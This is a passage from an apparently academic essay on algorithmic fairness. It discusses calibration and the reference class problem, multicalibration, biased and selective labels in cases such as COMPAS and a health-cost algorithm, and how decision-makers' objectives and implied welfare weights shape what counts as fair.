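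Checking more groups helps, but only a perfect predictor is calibrated in every group a designer might check. Suppose 100 people score 0.8, and 80 of them are positives. The 20 negatives are also a group, and none of them is positive, though all of them score 0.8. Any imperfect predictor has a group like this.

### The reference class problem

The difficulty is much older than predictive algorithms. It goes back to the logician John Venn, and the philosopher Hans Reichenbach named it the reference class problem. To estimate the probability of a single event, we have to place it in a class of similar events and count, but every event belongs to many classes with different frequencies. In an example from *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), an insurer who asks only for a client's age will assign the client the risk of people born in the same year. The insurer would get a different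 figure by grouping the same client with other men.

Sometimes one reference class is plainly better than another. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, recount how a white woman at the Cosmos Club in Washington gave the historian John Hope Franklin, a black member, her coat check and ordered him to bring her coat. Most of the club's attendants were black and few of its members were, so race was some evidence of who worked there. But all the attendants wore uniforms, so dress would have been a better guide.

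Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. In the hospital, this favours "black women" over "women". But each further fact about a patient shrinks the class, until it contains only that patient and has no reliable statistics. Two narrow classes can also overlap without either containing the other, as "black women" and "women over 70" do. Hu adds that even a general solution would not save the usual account of calibration. A hospital that could identify the right class for each patient could look up the frequency in that class, and would not need to know that its scores were calibrated.

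*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) replies that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem", because individuals have no true probabilities to discover. Angelina Jolie's doctors put her risk of breast cancer at 87%, presumably using data on women with the same genetic mutation. On this view, she could rightly call that her own risk as long as she understood that the number depended on the method. It is then sensible to choose a method that promises calibration on the "sets of interest". This resolves the metaphysical problem but leaves a practical one, because people are interested in different sets. The hospital's finance office may care only that 160 of the 400 patients return, as the scores predict, while a black woman who was not offered a nurse has reason to care about a smaller set of patients.

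### How much of calibration survives

In the hospital, women who score 0.4 have, on average, the same risk as men who score 0.4. A defender of calibration could limit their claim to these group averages, but Hu thinks that offers "cold comfort" to individuals. Hedden makes a stronger claim, about unfairness to a person because of their group. Hu objects that if a decision-maker acts on the score alone, no statistic can show whether they treated someone as a woman, as a 35-year-old or as both.

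I would not follow the objection all the way, and Hu does not either.

Hu accepts that if scores are miscalibrated, some people with identical scores face different risks, and leaves open the possibility that calibration is a useful diagnostic. So a failed calibration test is evidence of a problem. The objection is stronger against treating a passed test as a certificate, because there may be errors as large as the hospital's in the combinations that nobody checked.

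Hu extends the point to other criteria. The philosopher Benjamin Eva proposes "base rate tracking", which requires any difference in how an algorithm treats two groups to match a difference in their base rates. Eva argues that it is unfair to treat white loan applicants as much less likely to default than black applicants if the two groups default equally often. Hu shares the intuition, but notes that it concerns individual applicants, and that we can learn about an applicant from base rates by race only if race is the right reference class. The same problem arises with error rates. A patient might face a 10% chance of a false alarm as a woman and a 30% chance as someone over 70. Even if the rates for women and men were equal, she would not know which figure applied to her.

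Hu suspects that simple examples helped hide the problem. The people in Hedden's rooms and Long's discussion sections each belong to one group, so nobody has to ask which group matters. And because Hedden's original labels give each coin's exact bias, no further fact could improve the prediction.

Even an example with two features can mislead. In one of Eva's examples, an algorithm scores drivers by their credit record alone, giving 1/20 to those with good credit and 1/10 to those with bad credit. Old drivers with bad credit have twice the accident rate of those with good credit, 1/20 instead of 1/40. Young drivers have a rate of 3/80 whatever their credit. Compared with young drivers, old drivers with good credit are therefore scored too harshly, and those with bad credit too leniently. Eva considers the algorithm fair to both age groups because these errors offset each other. Hu disagrees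 because the algorithm sorts young drivers by credit, which has no bearing on their accidents. This sorting seems excusable only because the example includes no other data, whereas a real insurer has plenty.

### Multicalibration

Computer scientists have developed a partial remedy. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) starts from a form of discrimination that calibration allows. A bank could give every member of a disadvantaged community the community's average probability of repaying a loan. The scores would be calibrated for the community, but its creditworthy members could not borrow.

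Multicalibration requires a predictor to be approximately calibrated in every group in a collection C. For each group S in C and each score v, the share of positives among members of S who score v must be within a small tolerance α of v, with an allowance for scores that very few members receive. The groups can overlap, and nobody has to list them by hand. C could contain every group defined by a combination of four recorded attributes, such as women over 60 who live alone and have diabetes. With 50 yes-or-no attributes, there are about 3.7 million such groups.

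The algorithm repeatedly searches for a group and a score at which the predictions are off, and corrects them. Suppose the hospital's collection contains the two races, the two sexes and black women. The algorithm finds that 60% of the black women who score 0.4 return, so it raises their scores to 0.6. The only women still at 0.4 are white, and 20% of them return, so it lowers their scores to 0.2. In the same way, it lowers the black men's scores to 0.2 and raises the white men's to 0.6. Adding black women to the collection has corrected the scores for all four combinations of race and sex, and the average squared error has fallen from 0.24 to 0.20. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a designer can make an existing model multicalibrated with almost no loss of accuracy.

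They also give a reason not to demand calibration in every conceivable group. A year ahead, a forecaster gives each of ten days an 80% chance of rain in city A and a 20% chance in city B. It rains on eight of the days in A and two in B. The mayor of city A might complain that the forecast gave too high a chance of rain on the two dry days, but nobody could have known in advance which days those would be. A group made up of a predictor's mistakes can't be identified in advance either, so it seems unreasonable to blame a designer for missing it. The hospital doesn't have this excuse, because it had every patient's race and sex on file.

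Hu answers that any imperfect model remains miscalibrated for some groups. Multicalibration makes individual scores more likely to be right, but it does not ensure they mean the same thing.

Multicalibration also takes data. In the bound that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove, the number of records grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, so going from a thousand groups to a million only doubles it. Group size matters far more, because including groups a tenth as large multiplies the bound by about 32. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) establishes how the number of records needed depends on precision, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the permitted error takes about four times as many records for ordinary calibration, but about eight times as many for multicalibration if the collection of groups may grow as the error shrinks. For a fixed collection, the factor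 is still four.

### Many people and one person

Roth and Tolbert distinguish the problem of finding one person's probability from the problem of disagreement between models. Two models may fit the data equally well in every group anyone has checked and still give many people very different scores. Whether a patient gets a nurse could then depend on which model the hospital happened to buy. Roth and Tolbert argue that this second problem can be resolved when predictions cover many people, because the people the models score differently form a group to test.

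Suppose the first model gives 1,000 patients much higher scores than the second does, averaging 0.5 and 0.3 respectively, and 460 of them return. The second model's average is 16 percentage points too low, so the hospital can raise that model's scores for these patients. However many had returned, at least one model would have been off by 10 points or more, half the gap between their averages. Each correction lowers a model's average squared error, which cannot fall below zero, so the corrections must eventually stop, and they stop only when the models roughly agree about nearly everyone.

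Roth and Tolbert calculate that, ignoring constant factors, it takes on the order of 800 rounds and 34,000 records to get two fairly accurate models to agree to within 5 points on 95% of people. Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, tried the procedure on five datasets, including the COMPAS data, and found that the models' predictions became almost identical.

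This makes the choice between models much less arbitrary but, as Roth and Tolbert acknowledge, does not settle the probability for any one patient. Two models can agree because both lack the same important fact, such as whether a patient lives alone. The remaining disagreements may also affect some groups more than others. If the models still differ on 5% of patients, a community that makes up 3% of all patients could fall entirely within that 5%.

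### Who chooses the groups

Someone has to choose which groups to test for calibration, because the mathematics does not determine them. *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (2025) observes that the choice of groups is independent of the choice of which notion of calibration to apply to them. Eva would test only groups that are "significant" because of their social, political, economic and historical origins. That rule is defensible, but someone still has to decide which groups qualify, and Hu objects that it permits systematic mistreatment based on any grouping that nobody has marked as significant.

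The choice of groups begins with what an institution records. A hospital that never asks about disability cannot test its scores for disabled patients. Someone then decides which recorded attributes to combine and how large a group must be to be tested. In a group of 25 people who all score 0.4, chance alone can easily move the share of positives by nearly 20 percentage points in either direction, so an auditor could miss an error as large as the one about black women. With 400 people, the margin is about 5 points. Small groups are partly a result of policy, because a hospital could pool its records with other hospitals or collect them for longer.

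A small subgroup also has little effect on the average of the group it belongs to. If 900 white women and 100 black women score 0.4, the score is calibrated for women if 38% of the white women and 58% of the black women return. Hu has a related worry that judging fairness by a group's average member tends to reflect the group's better-placed members and neglect its most marginalised.

Multicalibration gives designers much less discretion over which groups to name. A designer who tests every combination of four attributes can discover that the model misjudges black women without having foreseen it. A longer list of groups requires little extra data, so designers have little excuse for a short list, although searching a long one can take a lot of computation. *On the Role of Calibration in Benchmarking Algorithmic Fairness for Skin Cancer Detection* (2025) describes a test that looks for miscalibration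 among all the subgroups in the audit data, without a predefined list.

An institution still chooses what to record, and recording less can even make multicalibration easier to satisfy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues concede that their guarantee may not be meaningful if the attributes are too limited to identify a community's creditworthy members. In the extreme case, where a bank knows only whether each applicant belongs to the community, giving every member the community average satisfies multicalibration. Recording rent payments would create new groups in which the same scores could be miscalibrated.

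Outsiders can challenge such choices if they have the data. Behzad and colleagues show that when one model is accurate for a large enough minority, reconciling other models with it makes them more accurate for that minority too. A patients' organisation with a good model of its own could therefore expose an error that the hospital had never looked for. But the organisation would need the hospital's scores and patient outcomes, and the hospital can usually decide whether to release them.

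## Who defines and records the outcome being predicted

The Y in the fairness formulas is always an entry in somebody's records, which computer scientists call a label. Calibration, predictive parity and equalised odds all compare predictions with the label, so errors in the label affect all three. Even a patients' organisation that obtained a hospital's data on readmission scores would be comparing the scores with the hospital's own record of who came back. A patient who fell ill again and went to a different hospital would be counted as not having returned. The COMPAS dispute shows how easy this problem is to overlook. ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about which statistics mattered, but both used arrests to establish who had reoffended.

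### Equal conduct, unequal records

Suppose 1,000 people on probation live in North and another 1,000 in South, and 40% of each group commit an offence within two years. The police patrol North more heavily, so they record 75% of offenders there and 37.5% in South. They never record anyone who has not offended. The records therefore contain 300 offenders in North and 150 in South. A model trained on these records, with area as its only input, will give everyone in North a score of 0.30 and everyone in South a score of 0.15.

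These scores are perfectly calibrated to the records, but they underestimate actual conduct by 10 percentage points in North and 25 in South. They therefore make people in North look twice as risky as people in South who behave the same way. Collecting more records of the same kind would only confirm the scores. A simulation in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* shows the same pattern. As the label became more distorted, the predictor stayed calibrated to it but became less and less calibrated to the true outcome.

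A test of equalised odds on the same records may show a problem or miss it, depending on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the system flags nobody, so the error rates are equal. At 0.2, it flags everyone in North and nobody in South, so the false positive rates are 100% and 0%. An auditor would notice that gap, but would see the same figures if the police had recorded every offence and people in North really had offended twice as often. The recorded rate is the share of people who offend multiplied by the probability that the police record an offender, and an auditor can't work out either number from the records alone. A recorded rate of 30% could mean that 40% of people offend and the police record 75% of them, or that 30% offend and the police record them all.

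A more informative tool can have the opposite problem. Suppose a tool flags 80% of offenders and 10% of non-offenders in both places, and the police are as likely to record the offenders it flags as the ones it misses. The table compares this tool with a version that the county has adjusted to equalise the error rates in its records.

| | Original, North | Original, South | Adjusted, North | Adjusted, South |
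|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offenders flagged | 320 of 400 | 320 of 400 | 320 of 400 | 320 of 400 |
| Non-offenders flagged | 60 of 600 (10%) | 60 of 600 (10%) | 116 of 600 (19%) | 38 of 600 (6%) |
| False negative rate in the records | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate in the records | 140 of 700 (20%) | 260 of 850 (31%) | 196 of 700 (28%) | 238 of 850 (28%) |

The original tool satisfies equalised odds when measured against what people actually did. Measured against police records, it seems unfair to South, because the police missed 250 offenders there and the tool correctly flags 200 of them. The adjusted tool satisfies equalised odds in the records, but it flags innocent people in North three times as often as innocent people in South.

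*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) reports a similar reversal in software that outlines objects in pictures, and calls it the "biased ruler effect". On one set of photographs, when the researchers raised label corruption from 50% to 75%, the performance gap between groups appeared to shrink from 11.4% to 10.0%, but measured against clean labels it grew from 5.5% to 17.0%.

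Leaving out information can sometimes improve a model. If the county hid people's addresses from the first model, everyone would score 0.225. That score is miscalibrated to the records in both places, but it is equally wrong about the conduct of both groups. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, make this point with simulated data in which a person's neighbourhood correctly predicts more arrests but wrongly suggests more crime. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) restates their condition for leaving a feature out, which is that the feature correlates with the recorded outcome and the true outcome in opposite directions after allowing for the other features. The condition is hard to check without some knowledge of the true outcome.

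### Cost in place of need

Records can also be complete and accurate but measure the wrong thing. The best-known case is the American health tool that predicted costs instead of illness. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the health of Black and White patients who had received the same score from the tool. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the study covered 49,618 primary care patients at one academic hospital, 6,079 of them Black and 43,539 White.

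At a given score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* estimates that removing the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes that the tool predicted costs, its assigned task, equally well for both groups. But less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, so an accurate forecast of spending was a poor guide to need.

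Later research has focused on choosing the target before building the model. The same paper tests a method for comparing possible targets (total costs, avoidable costs and the number of active chronic conditions) and reports that a sample of 1,024 patients, balanced by race, was enough to identify the least biased target.

A label is often a poor measure of the outcome of interest and also biased against some groups. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) describes a company that trains a model to predict performance reviews so that it can hire good employees. Reviews are only a rough measure of how good an employee is, and managers often mark some groups down unfairly. A model could meet a fairness criterion for predicted reviews and still pass the managers' prejudice on to new applicants.

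### Diagnoses and blood tests

Diabetes is a rare case in which researchers could compare an institution's label with a better one. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing equitable algorithms*, used a national health survey of about 18,000 American adults. Participants reported whether a doctor had ever diagnosed them with diabetes, and all of them took a blood test. Doctors can diagnose only the patients they see, and Black patients visit primary care doctors less often than white patients with the same health-related attributes.

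The researchers trained a model to predict a doctor's diagnosis from age, body mass index and race or ethnicity. They compared its scores with a fuller label that combined diagnoses and blood tests. The scores underestimated risk for every group, most of all for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. Screening is generally worthwhile for people whose risk exceeds 1.5%, so a clinic using the model would fail to screen some people who would benefit, most often in those three groups. Including race as an input did not solve the problem, because the model was still trained to predict diagnoses.

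### Outcomes that exist only for some people

A bank learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them, and a defendant in jail cannot miss a court date. Researchers call such outcomes selective labels, because an earlier decision determines whose outcomes anyone can observe.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women would all repay a loan, and a bank lends to 90 of the men and 40 of the women. If the bank refuses those it predicts will default, its false positive rate is 10% for the men and 60% for the women. But the bank has repayment records only for the people it accepted, so the rate calculated from those records is zero for both groups. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove that this gap between groups is always zero when calculated only from accepted applicants. They also show that two other measures of fairness can be equal among accepted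 applicants but unequal among all applicants.

The bank could fill in the missing outcomes with predictions, but prediction errors would then distort each group's estimated repayment rate in proportion to the share of its applicants the bank refused. If the bank refuses 70% of women and 20% of men, and its predictions overstate the share of refused applicants who would repay by 10 percentage points in each group, the estimated repayment rate for all applicants will be 7 points too high for women and 2 points too high for men. The estimated gap between them will therefore be off by 5 points.

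The bank could get better evidence by lending to some people it would normally refuse, but only the bank can run that experiment. In other settings, such an experiment may be unacceptable. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points out that collecting the missing outcomes could mean releasing potential criminals or leaving sick people untreated.

Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, show how much an auditor can learn without such an experiment. If people with the same recorded attributes have the same chance of the outcome whether or not their outcomes are observed, the auditor can estimate the trade-off between fairness and accuracy from the observed cases. This assumption may fail if a judge detains defendants partly because of their manner in court, which the data do not include.

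Liu and colleagues can still reach a conclusion without the assumption when accuracy means the share of correct decisions and fairness means statistical parity. An algorithm is efficient if no other algorithm could improve its fairness or its accuracy for one group without making another of these worse. Liu and colleagues test whether an existing yes-or-no algorithm would be efficient under any possible pattern of missing outcomes. If it would not, they construct a single replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. This could matter in court, because American employment law forbids a practice with a disparate impact if a less discriminatory one would serve the employer's legitimate interests.

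Institutions also influence who appears in their data and what happens to them. Fawkes and colleagues give the example of a firm with such a bad reputation that women do not apply, so comparing its hires with its applicants makes it look fair. A bank that charges one group higher interest makes default more likely in that group, and can then cite the defaults as a reason to lend less to that group. Fawkes and colleagues examined 14 datasets commonly used in fairness research and found that every one had a poor proxy, selection bias or this kind of influence on outcomes, and about 60% had all three.

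### Distorted records and real differences

Recorded outcomes can differ between groups because the data are distorted or because the predicted event occurs at different rates. Mayson (2019) draws this distinction in *Bias In, Bias Out*, a law review article on predicting crime. Black and white Americans use marijuana at similar rates, but the police have arrested black people for it much more often, so arrest records overstate the difference in use. White men commit a disproportionate share of high-stakes financial crime because they hold most of the senior jobs in finance. For violent crime, some researchers believe that racial differences in arrests mainly reflect differences in offending. Mayson takes no position on this, and attributes any real differences to social and economic conditions, not to anything innate.

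If the records are distorted, the remedy is to correct them or predict something else. Correcting them requires knowing the size of the distortion, which Mayson says is "hardly ever" known. In 2017, American police agencies reported clearing 45.6% of violent offences and 17.6% of property offences by arrest, and they usually do not know who committed the rest. A court could predict arrests for violence instead of arrests for anything, since arrests for petty offences are weak evidence of danger. But violent crime may be too rare to predict well, and its records can be distorted too, for instance if white communities report less of their domestic violence. If no reliable record exists, Mayson thinks courts should stop making the prediction. Asking judges to rely on their own impressions would not help, because those impressions come from the same unequal past.

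If the difference is real, correcting the data creates an error. Suppose the police in the earlier example had recorded every offence, and 30% of people in North and 15% in South really did offend. A county that wrongly assumed half of South's offenders were missing from the records would double South's scores and detain people who pose little risk. If it lowered North's scores instead, it would miss more offences in North, and most of the victims would be people who live there. Mayson would keep the estimates but change the response to them, offering support to people at high risk where possible instead of restraining them.

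A real difference between groups can still result from injustice. Traag and Waltman (2022), in *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness*, define a bias as an unjustified direct causal effect, and call an outcome unfair if a bias contributes to it anywhere along the causal chain. If discrimination keeps one group out of well-paid work, and poverty leads to more theft, then the resulting difference in theft rates is unfair by their definition, even if the thefts are recorded perfectly. They add that data cannot settle whether an effect is justified. A county can use Mayson's distinction to judge whether its records are accurate, but not whether the conditions they describe are just.

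### Ordinary measurement error

A statistician might reply that this is ordinary measurement error. Epidemiologists have long known that a disease register can miss more cases in one group than in another, and they have methods for dealing with this without considering power. If an auditor knows that the police record 75% of offenders in North and 37.5% in South, dividing the recorded rates by those figures gives the true rate of 40% in both. If the auditor knows only that the figure for South is between 30% and 60%, the true rate there must be between 25% and 50%, limits that researchers call bounds.

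*Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) applied this approach to COMPAS. To keep the analysis simple, it assumed that the police had caught every black defendant who reoffended but had missed some white defendants who did. If 20 white reoffenders, all with a score of 8, had escaped arrest, COMPAS would fail a standard statistical test of calibration for reoffending. If no more than a tenth of the reoffenders at any score could have escaped, 30 would be enough. Both numbers are small compared with the 1,488 white defendants who had no new arrest.

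They also considered what would follow if enough white defendants had escaped arrest to make the true rates of reoffending equal. Under most assumptions about which defendants had escaped arrest, the gaps in error rates were larger than in the arrest records, even though unequal base rates are what make the criteria conflict.

Hidden offences can also make a tool look worse than it is. A risk score that Fogliato and colleagues built from Pennsylvania sentencing data seemed to overestimate the risk of white offenders. It would have been calibrated for actual reoffending if 6.9% of the white reoffenders had gone undetected and had the scores needed to correct the apparent error. These cases are extreme, because the hidden offenders have whatever scores would change the result most. They show that arrest records cannot establish that COMPAS was calibrated for actual reoffending, but not that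 it was miscalibrated.

When Fawkes and colleagues calculated bounds for models trained on their 14 datasets, statistical parity was the most robust fairness criterion, because it does not use the outcome, and predictive parity was the most fragile. For one model designed to satisfy equalised odds, they could no longer rule out the largest possible violation once they allowed for 5% wrong labels and 5% missing people. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found that biased labels damaged fairness considerably more than having too few examples from the disadvantaged group. A developer who responds to unfairness by collecting more data about that group may therefore be fixing the smaller problem.

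The measurement-error reply works less well for health costs, because the hospital's spending figures could be perfectly accurate. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity test would have approved cost as a reliable measure. That depends on what is being tested. Cost may be a good measure of how much care people use, but it would have failed a test of whether it measures illness equally well for Black and White patients, and Obermeyer and colleagues in effect ran that test. Statistics can show how well cost tracks illness once somebody has decided that illness is what matters, and that decision is part of power over design.

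### Where a second record could come from

Information from outside the original records narrows the bounds. The diabetes survey provided it by testing people whether or not they had seen a doctor. Surveys of drug use can similarly supplement arrest records, though people may not answer honestly. An auditor does not need a better label for everyone. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) combines a small set of labelled health records with a much larger unlabelled set to estimate differences between groups. In such cases, the main obstacles are the cost of the extra labels and getting access to the institution's scores.

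Errors in the recorded outcome are much harder to detect when the institution under scrutiny keeps the only record. A prison might predict which inmates will break its rules when the only evidence of rule-breaking is the guards' reports. If guards report one group twice as often for the same behaviour, there is no independent evidence to check their reports against. A welfare office such as Amsterdam's may likewise have only its own past investigations to show who received money wrongly. Comparing otherwise similar people does not solve the problem if the comparison relies on the same records. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) compares the risk scores of people of different races with the same age, gender and criminal history, but its initial comparison has to measure criminal history by arrests, and two people with the same number of arrests may have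 committed very different numbers of offences.

The replacement algorithm of Liu and colleagues does not help the inmates either, because it allows for missing outcomes but treats the recorded ones as correct. The auditor would have to assume a range for how much misconduct the guards overlook in each group, and the guards know most about that. The prison can also change the algorithm's measured error rates without changing the algorithm itself, by having guards watch one group more closely. The guards' reports may then become training data for the next model.

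The prison could make its guarantee more credible by paying for a second record. For example, independent observers could review camera footage from randomly chosen hours and note every rule violation, without seeing the scores or the guards' reports. Even a few hundred hours might show whether guards overlook more in one group than another. If the prison refuses, it can still say its scores are calibrated to what guards write down, but it has much less basis for saying they are calibrated to what inmates do.

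## Who sets the objective that the algorithm serves

Even if the prison pays for a second record and its scores are calibrated to what inmates actually do, somebody still decided that the prison should predict rule-breaking and use the scores to withdraw privileges. It could instead have predicted which inmates would gain most from a literacy course. The fairness criteria take into account only the prison's concern with order, not inmates' concerns about time out of their cells and life after release.

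*Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Kasy and Abebe, 2020) builds a formal model around this difference.

### What the employer wants and what the applicant wants

In the model, a decision-maker either treats a person (W = 1) or does not (W = 0). Treatment can be a job, a loan or release on bail. M is what the decision-maker cares about, such as a worker's productivity. The algorithm predicts M, so it takes the place of the target outcome in the earlier formulas. Kasy and Abebe call it "merit", but it means only a person's usefulness for the decision-maker's purpose. Y now stands for what the person being assessed cares about, such as income or time in jail. Each treatment has a cost c, such as a wage, and the decision-maker maximises

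E[W(M − c)]

This is the net gain from the people treated, averaged over everyone assessed. Y does not appear in it.

The decision-maker cannot observe M and must estimate it from recorded features X. If m(x) is the average M among people with features x, the best rule is to treat everyone for whom m(x) exceeds c. A firm that pays a wage of 20 and expects three applicants to produce 30, 22 and 15 will hire the first two, for a net gain of 12. The third may need the job most, but need is not part of the firm's objective.

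Now suppose that M is either 0 or 1, that c lies between the two, and that the features reveal M perfectly. The firm hires everyone with M = 1 and nobody else. The average M among the people it hires is 1 in every group, so predictive parity holds. Equalised odds holds too, because the firm hires all the productive applicants in each group and none of the unproductive ones. The proof doesn't depend on how many people in each group are productive, or why. If 90% of men and 10% of women have M = 1 because girls cannot go to school, the firm will hire exactly those people and pass both tests.

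Kasy and Abebe conclude that these criteria use the decision-maker's objective as a moral standard. Under them, an employer who maximises profit with full information is fair by definition, and only a departure from profit maximisation can count as discrimination.

The mathematics here is the perfect-prediction exception in the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues, so its importance depends on what happens when predictions are less than perfect. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, proves that a firm close to the maximum profit must also be close to satisfying the criteria. The gap between two groups' false positive rates, for example, can be at most

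R / min(c, 1 − c) × (1/q₁ + 1/q₀)

R is the profit the firm loses compared with a firm that knows everyone's M, and q₁ and q₀ are the unproductive members of each group as a share of all applicants. If c is 0.5, the first factor is the share of applicants the firm misjudges. With two groups of equal size, each half productive, q₁ and q₀ are both a quarter and the second factor is 8. A firm that misjudges 1% of its applicants can then have a gap of at most 8 percentage points.

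COMPAS was wrong about roughly 35% of the defendants in ProPublica's data. At that error rate the bound exceeds 100 percentage points, so it rules nothing out. Kasy's summary of the result, that profit maximisation implies fairness, holds only for a decision-maker who knows nearly everything. If the county in the first worked example considered the two kinds of error equally bad, its decisions were already the best it could make with its information, yet they failed equalised odds. Meeting equalised odds can therefore require a decision-maker to act against its own objective, mainly where prediction is poor.

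### Fairer rules with more unequal results

Kasy and Abebe identify three limits of fairness criteria. The criteria legitimise any inequality justified by "merit". They apply only to treatment within the algorithm, without accounting for what people already have. They compare groups, so they do not measure inequality within a group. For each limit, Kasy and Abebe give an example of a change that brings a rule into line with predictive parity but makes outcomes more unequal.

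Suppose that 80% of men and 60% of women are productive, and that the wage is 0.5. A firm that knows only an applicant's sex hires everyone. Predictive parity fails, because the men it hires are more productive on average. The firm then buys a test that reveals each person's productivity and keeps only the productive workers. Predictive parity now holds, but 20% of the men and 40% of the women have lost their jobs. If there are as many men as women, and having a job counts as 1 and not having one as 0, the variance of outcomes has risen from 0 to 0.21.

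The second example concerns affirmative action. Half of the 400 applicants belong to a better-off group, and half of each group are productive. Being in the better-off group is worth one unit of Y, and so is having a job. At first, the firm receives a subsidy for each worse-off applicant it hires that is large enough to make even the unproductive ones worth hiring. Then the government abolishes the subsidy.

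| 100 applicants of each kind | Y with the subsidy | Y without it |
|---|---|---|
| Better-off, productive | 2 (hired) | 2 (hired) |
| Better-off, unproductive | 1 | 1 |
| Worse-off, productive | 1 (hired) | 1 (hired) |
| Worse-off, unproductive | 1 (hired) | 0 |

With the subsidy, everyone the firm hires from the better-off group is productive, but only half of those it hires from the other group are. Without it, everyone the firm hires is productive, so predictive parity holds. Removing the subsidy lowers the average outcome from 1.25 to 1 and raises the variance from (0.75² + 3 × 0.25²)/4, or 3/16, to (1² + 0 + 0 + 1²)/4, or 1/2.

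The firm also hires 300 people in the first case and only 200 in the second, so the example mixes a change in who gets jobs with a loss of jobs. The conflict remains if the firm has 200 jobs either way. Suppose that under affirmative action it gives 50 jobs to productive applicants from the better-off group, 100 to productive applicants from the worse-off group and 50 to unproductive applicants from the worse-off group. The average outcome is 1, as it is without the subsidy, but the variance is 1/4 instead of 1/2. Predictive parity fails, since 100% of the better-off hires are productive and only 67% of the worse-off hires are. The result is more equal, but 50 productive applicants from the better-off group miss out on a job.

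In the third example, productivity comes in degrees and the firm can observe it. The wage is 0.7, so hiring anyone with a productivity of 1 or more is profitable. The first group has 100 people at each of the levels 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the second has 200 people at level 1 and 200 at level 2. The firm hires 300 people from the first group, with an average productivity of 2, and all 400 from the second, with an average of 1.5. The difference in averages violates predictive parity, even though the firm is perfectly informed and maximises profit, so the proof above works only when merit is yes-or-no.

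The government then requires predictive parity, and the firm complies by dismissing the 200 people at level 1 in the second group. The average productivity of the remaining employees is now 2 in both groups. If a person's outcome is their productivity plus one unit for a job, the variance of outcomes rises from 1.23 to 1.61 overall and from 0.25 to 1 within the second group.

This example is a better argument against predictive parity than against fairness criteria in general. The original rule treated equally productive people alike, but the new one keeps people at level 1 in the first group and dismisses people at that level in the second. Hedden and Long both reject predictive parity as a requirement, so they could agree with Kasy and Abebe here.

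The example also shows why it matters who chooses how to comply. The firm could have met the requirement by hiring everyone, because the average productivity of each whole group is 1.5. That would have cost 70 units of profit, since each of the 100 extra workers costs 0.7 and produces nothing. Dismissing 200 people who each bring in 0.3 costs only 60. Hiring everyone would have reduced the variance of outcomes to 0.75, well below where it started. Both rules satisfy predictive parity perfectly, and a firm that maximises profit will choose the one that leaves people more unequal.

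### Implied welfare weights

Kasy and Abebe ask who chooses the objective. They propose to measure power by inferring from a rule whose welfare it seems to promote. An economist who designs a tax system usually begins by choosing welfare weights, which are how much an extra pound is worth when it goes to a poor person or a rich one, and then looks for the policy that does best according to them. Kasy and Abebe instead start with the policy and find the weights that would make it the best choice.

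Suppose someone places weight ω(x) on people with features x, and treatment improves those people's outcome Y by g(x) on average. That person would treat them if ω(x)g(x) exceeded the cost c. The weight must therefore be above c/g(x) if the rule treats them, below c/g(x) if it does not, and equal to c/g(x) if it treats them at random.

Suppose a council offers training places that cost £1,200 each. A place would raise a recent graduate's income by £1,000 and a lone parent's by £3,000, but the council gives places to graduates and refuses lone parents. The weight it puts on an extra pound of income must then be above 1.2 (1,200/1,000) for graduates and below 0.4 (1,200/3,000) for lone parents. The council acts as if an extra pound for a graduate were worth more than three times as much as one for a lone parent. If people over 50 would each gain £2,000 and the council allocates places to them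 by lottery, their weight is exactly 0.6 (1,200/2,000).

The calculation reveals a hidden priority, and a council might struggle to defend the figures in public. But it requires good estimates of how much each kind of person would gain, and it assumes that nobody else is affected. The second assumption is a problem in criminal justice. Jail makes a defendant worse off, so only a negative weight on the defendant's welfare could justify it in this calculation, as though the county gained from the defendant's loss. But the county may care about possible victims, whose welfare the calculation leaves out.

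### Powerful or lucky

Kasy and Abebe describe the weights as one measure of people's "effective social power". But the graduates may not have influenced the council's decision. Perhaps a funding agency pays the council according to how many people finish the course, and the council's algorithm favours graduates because they are the most likely to finish.

*Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) explains how the political theorist Brian Barry distinguished power from luck. Barry understood power as the ability to change outcomes in the direction one wants, and luck as the probability of getting what one wants without trying. If Mexico's interests tend to coincide with those of the United States more than Costa Rica's do, Mexico will get its way more often. On Barry's view, this makes Mexico luckier than Costa Rica but no more powerful.

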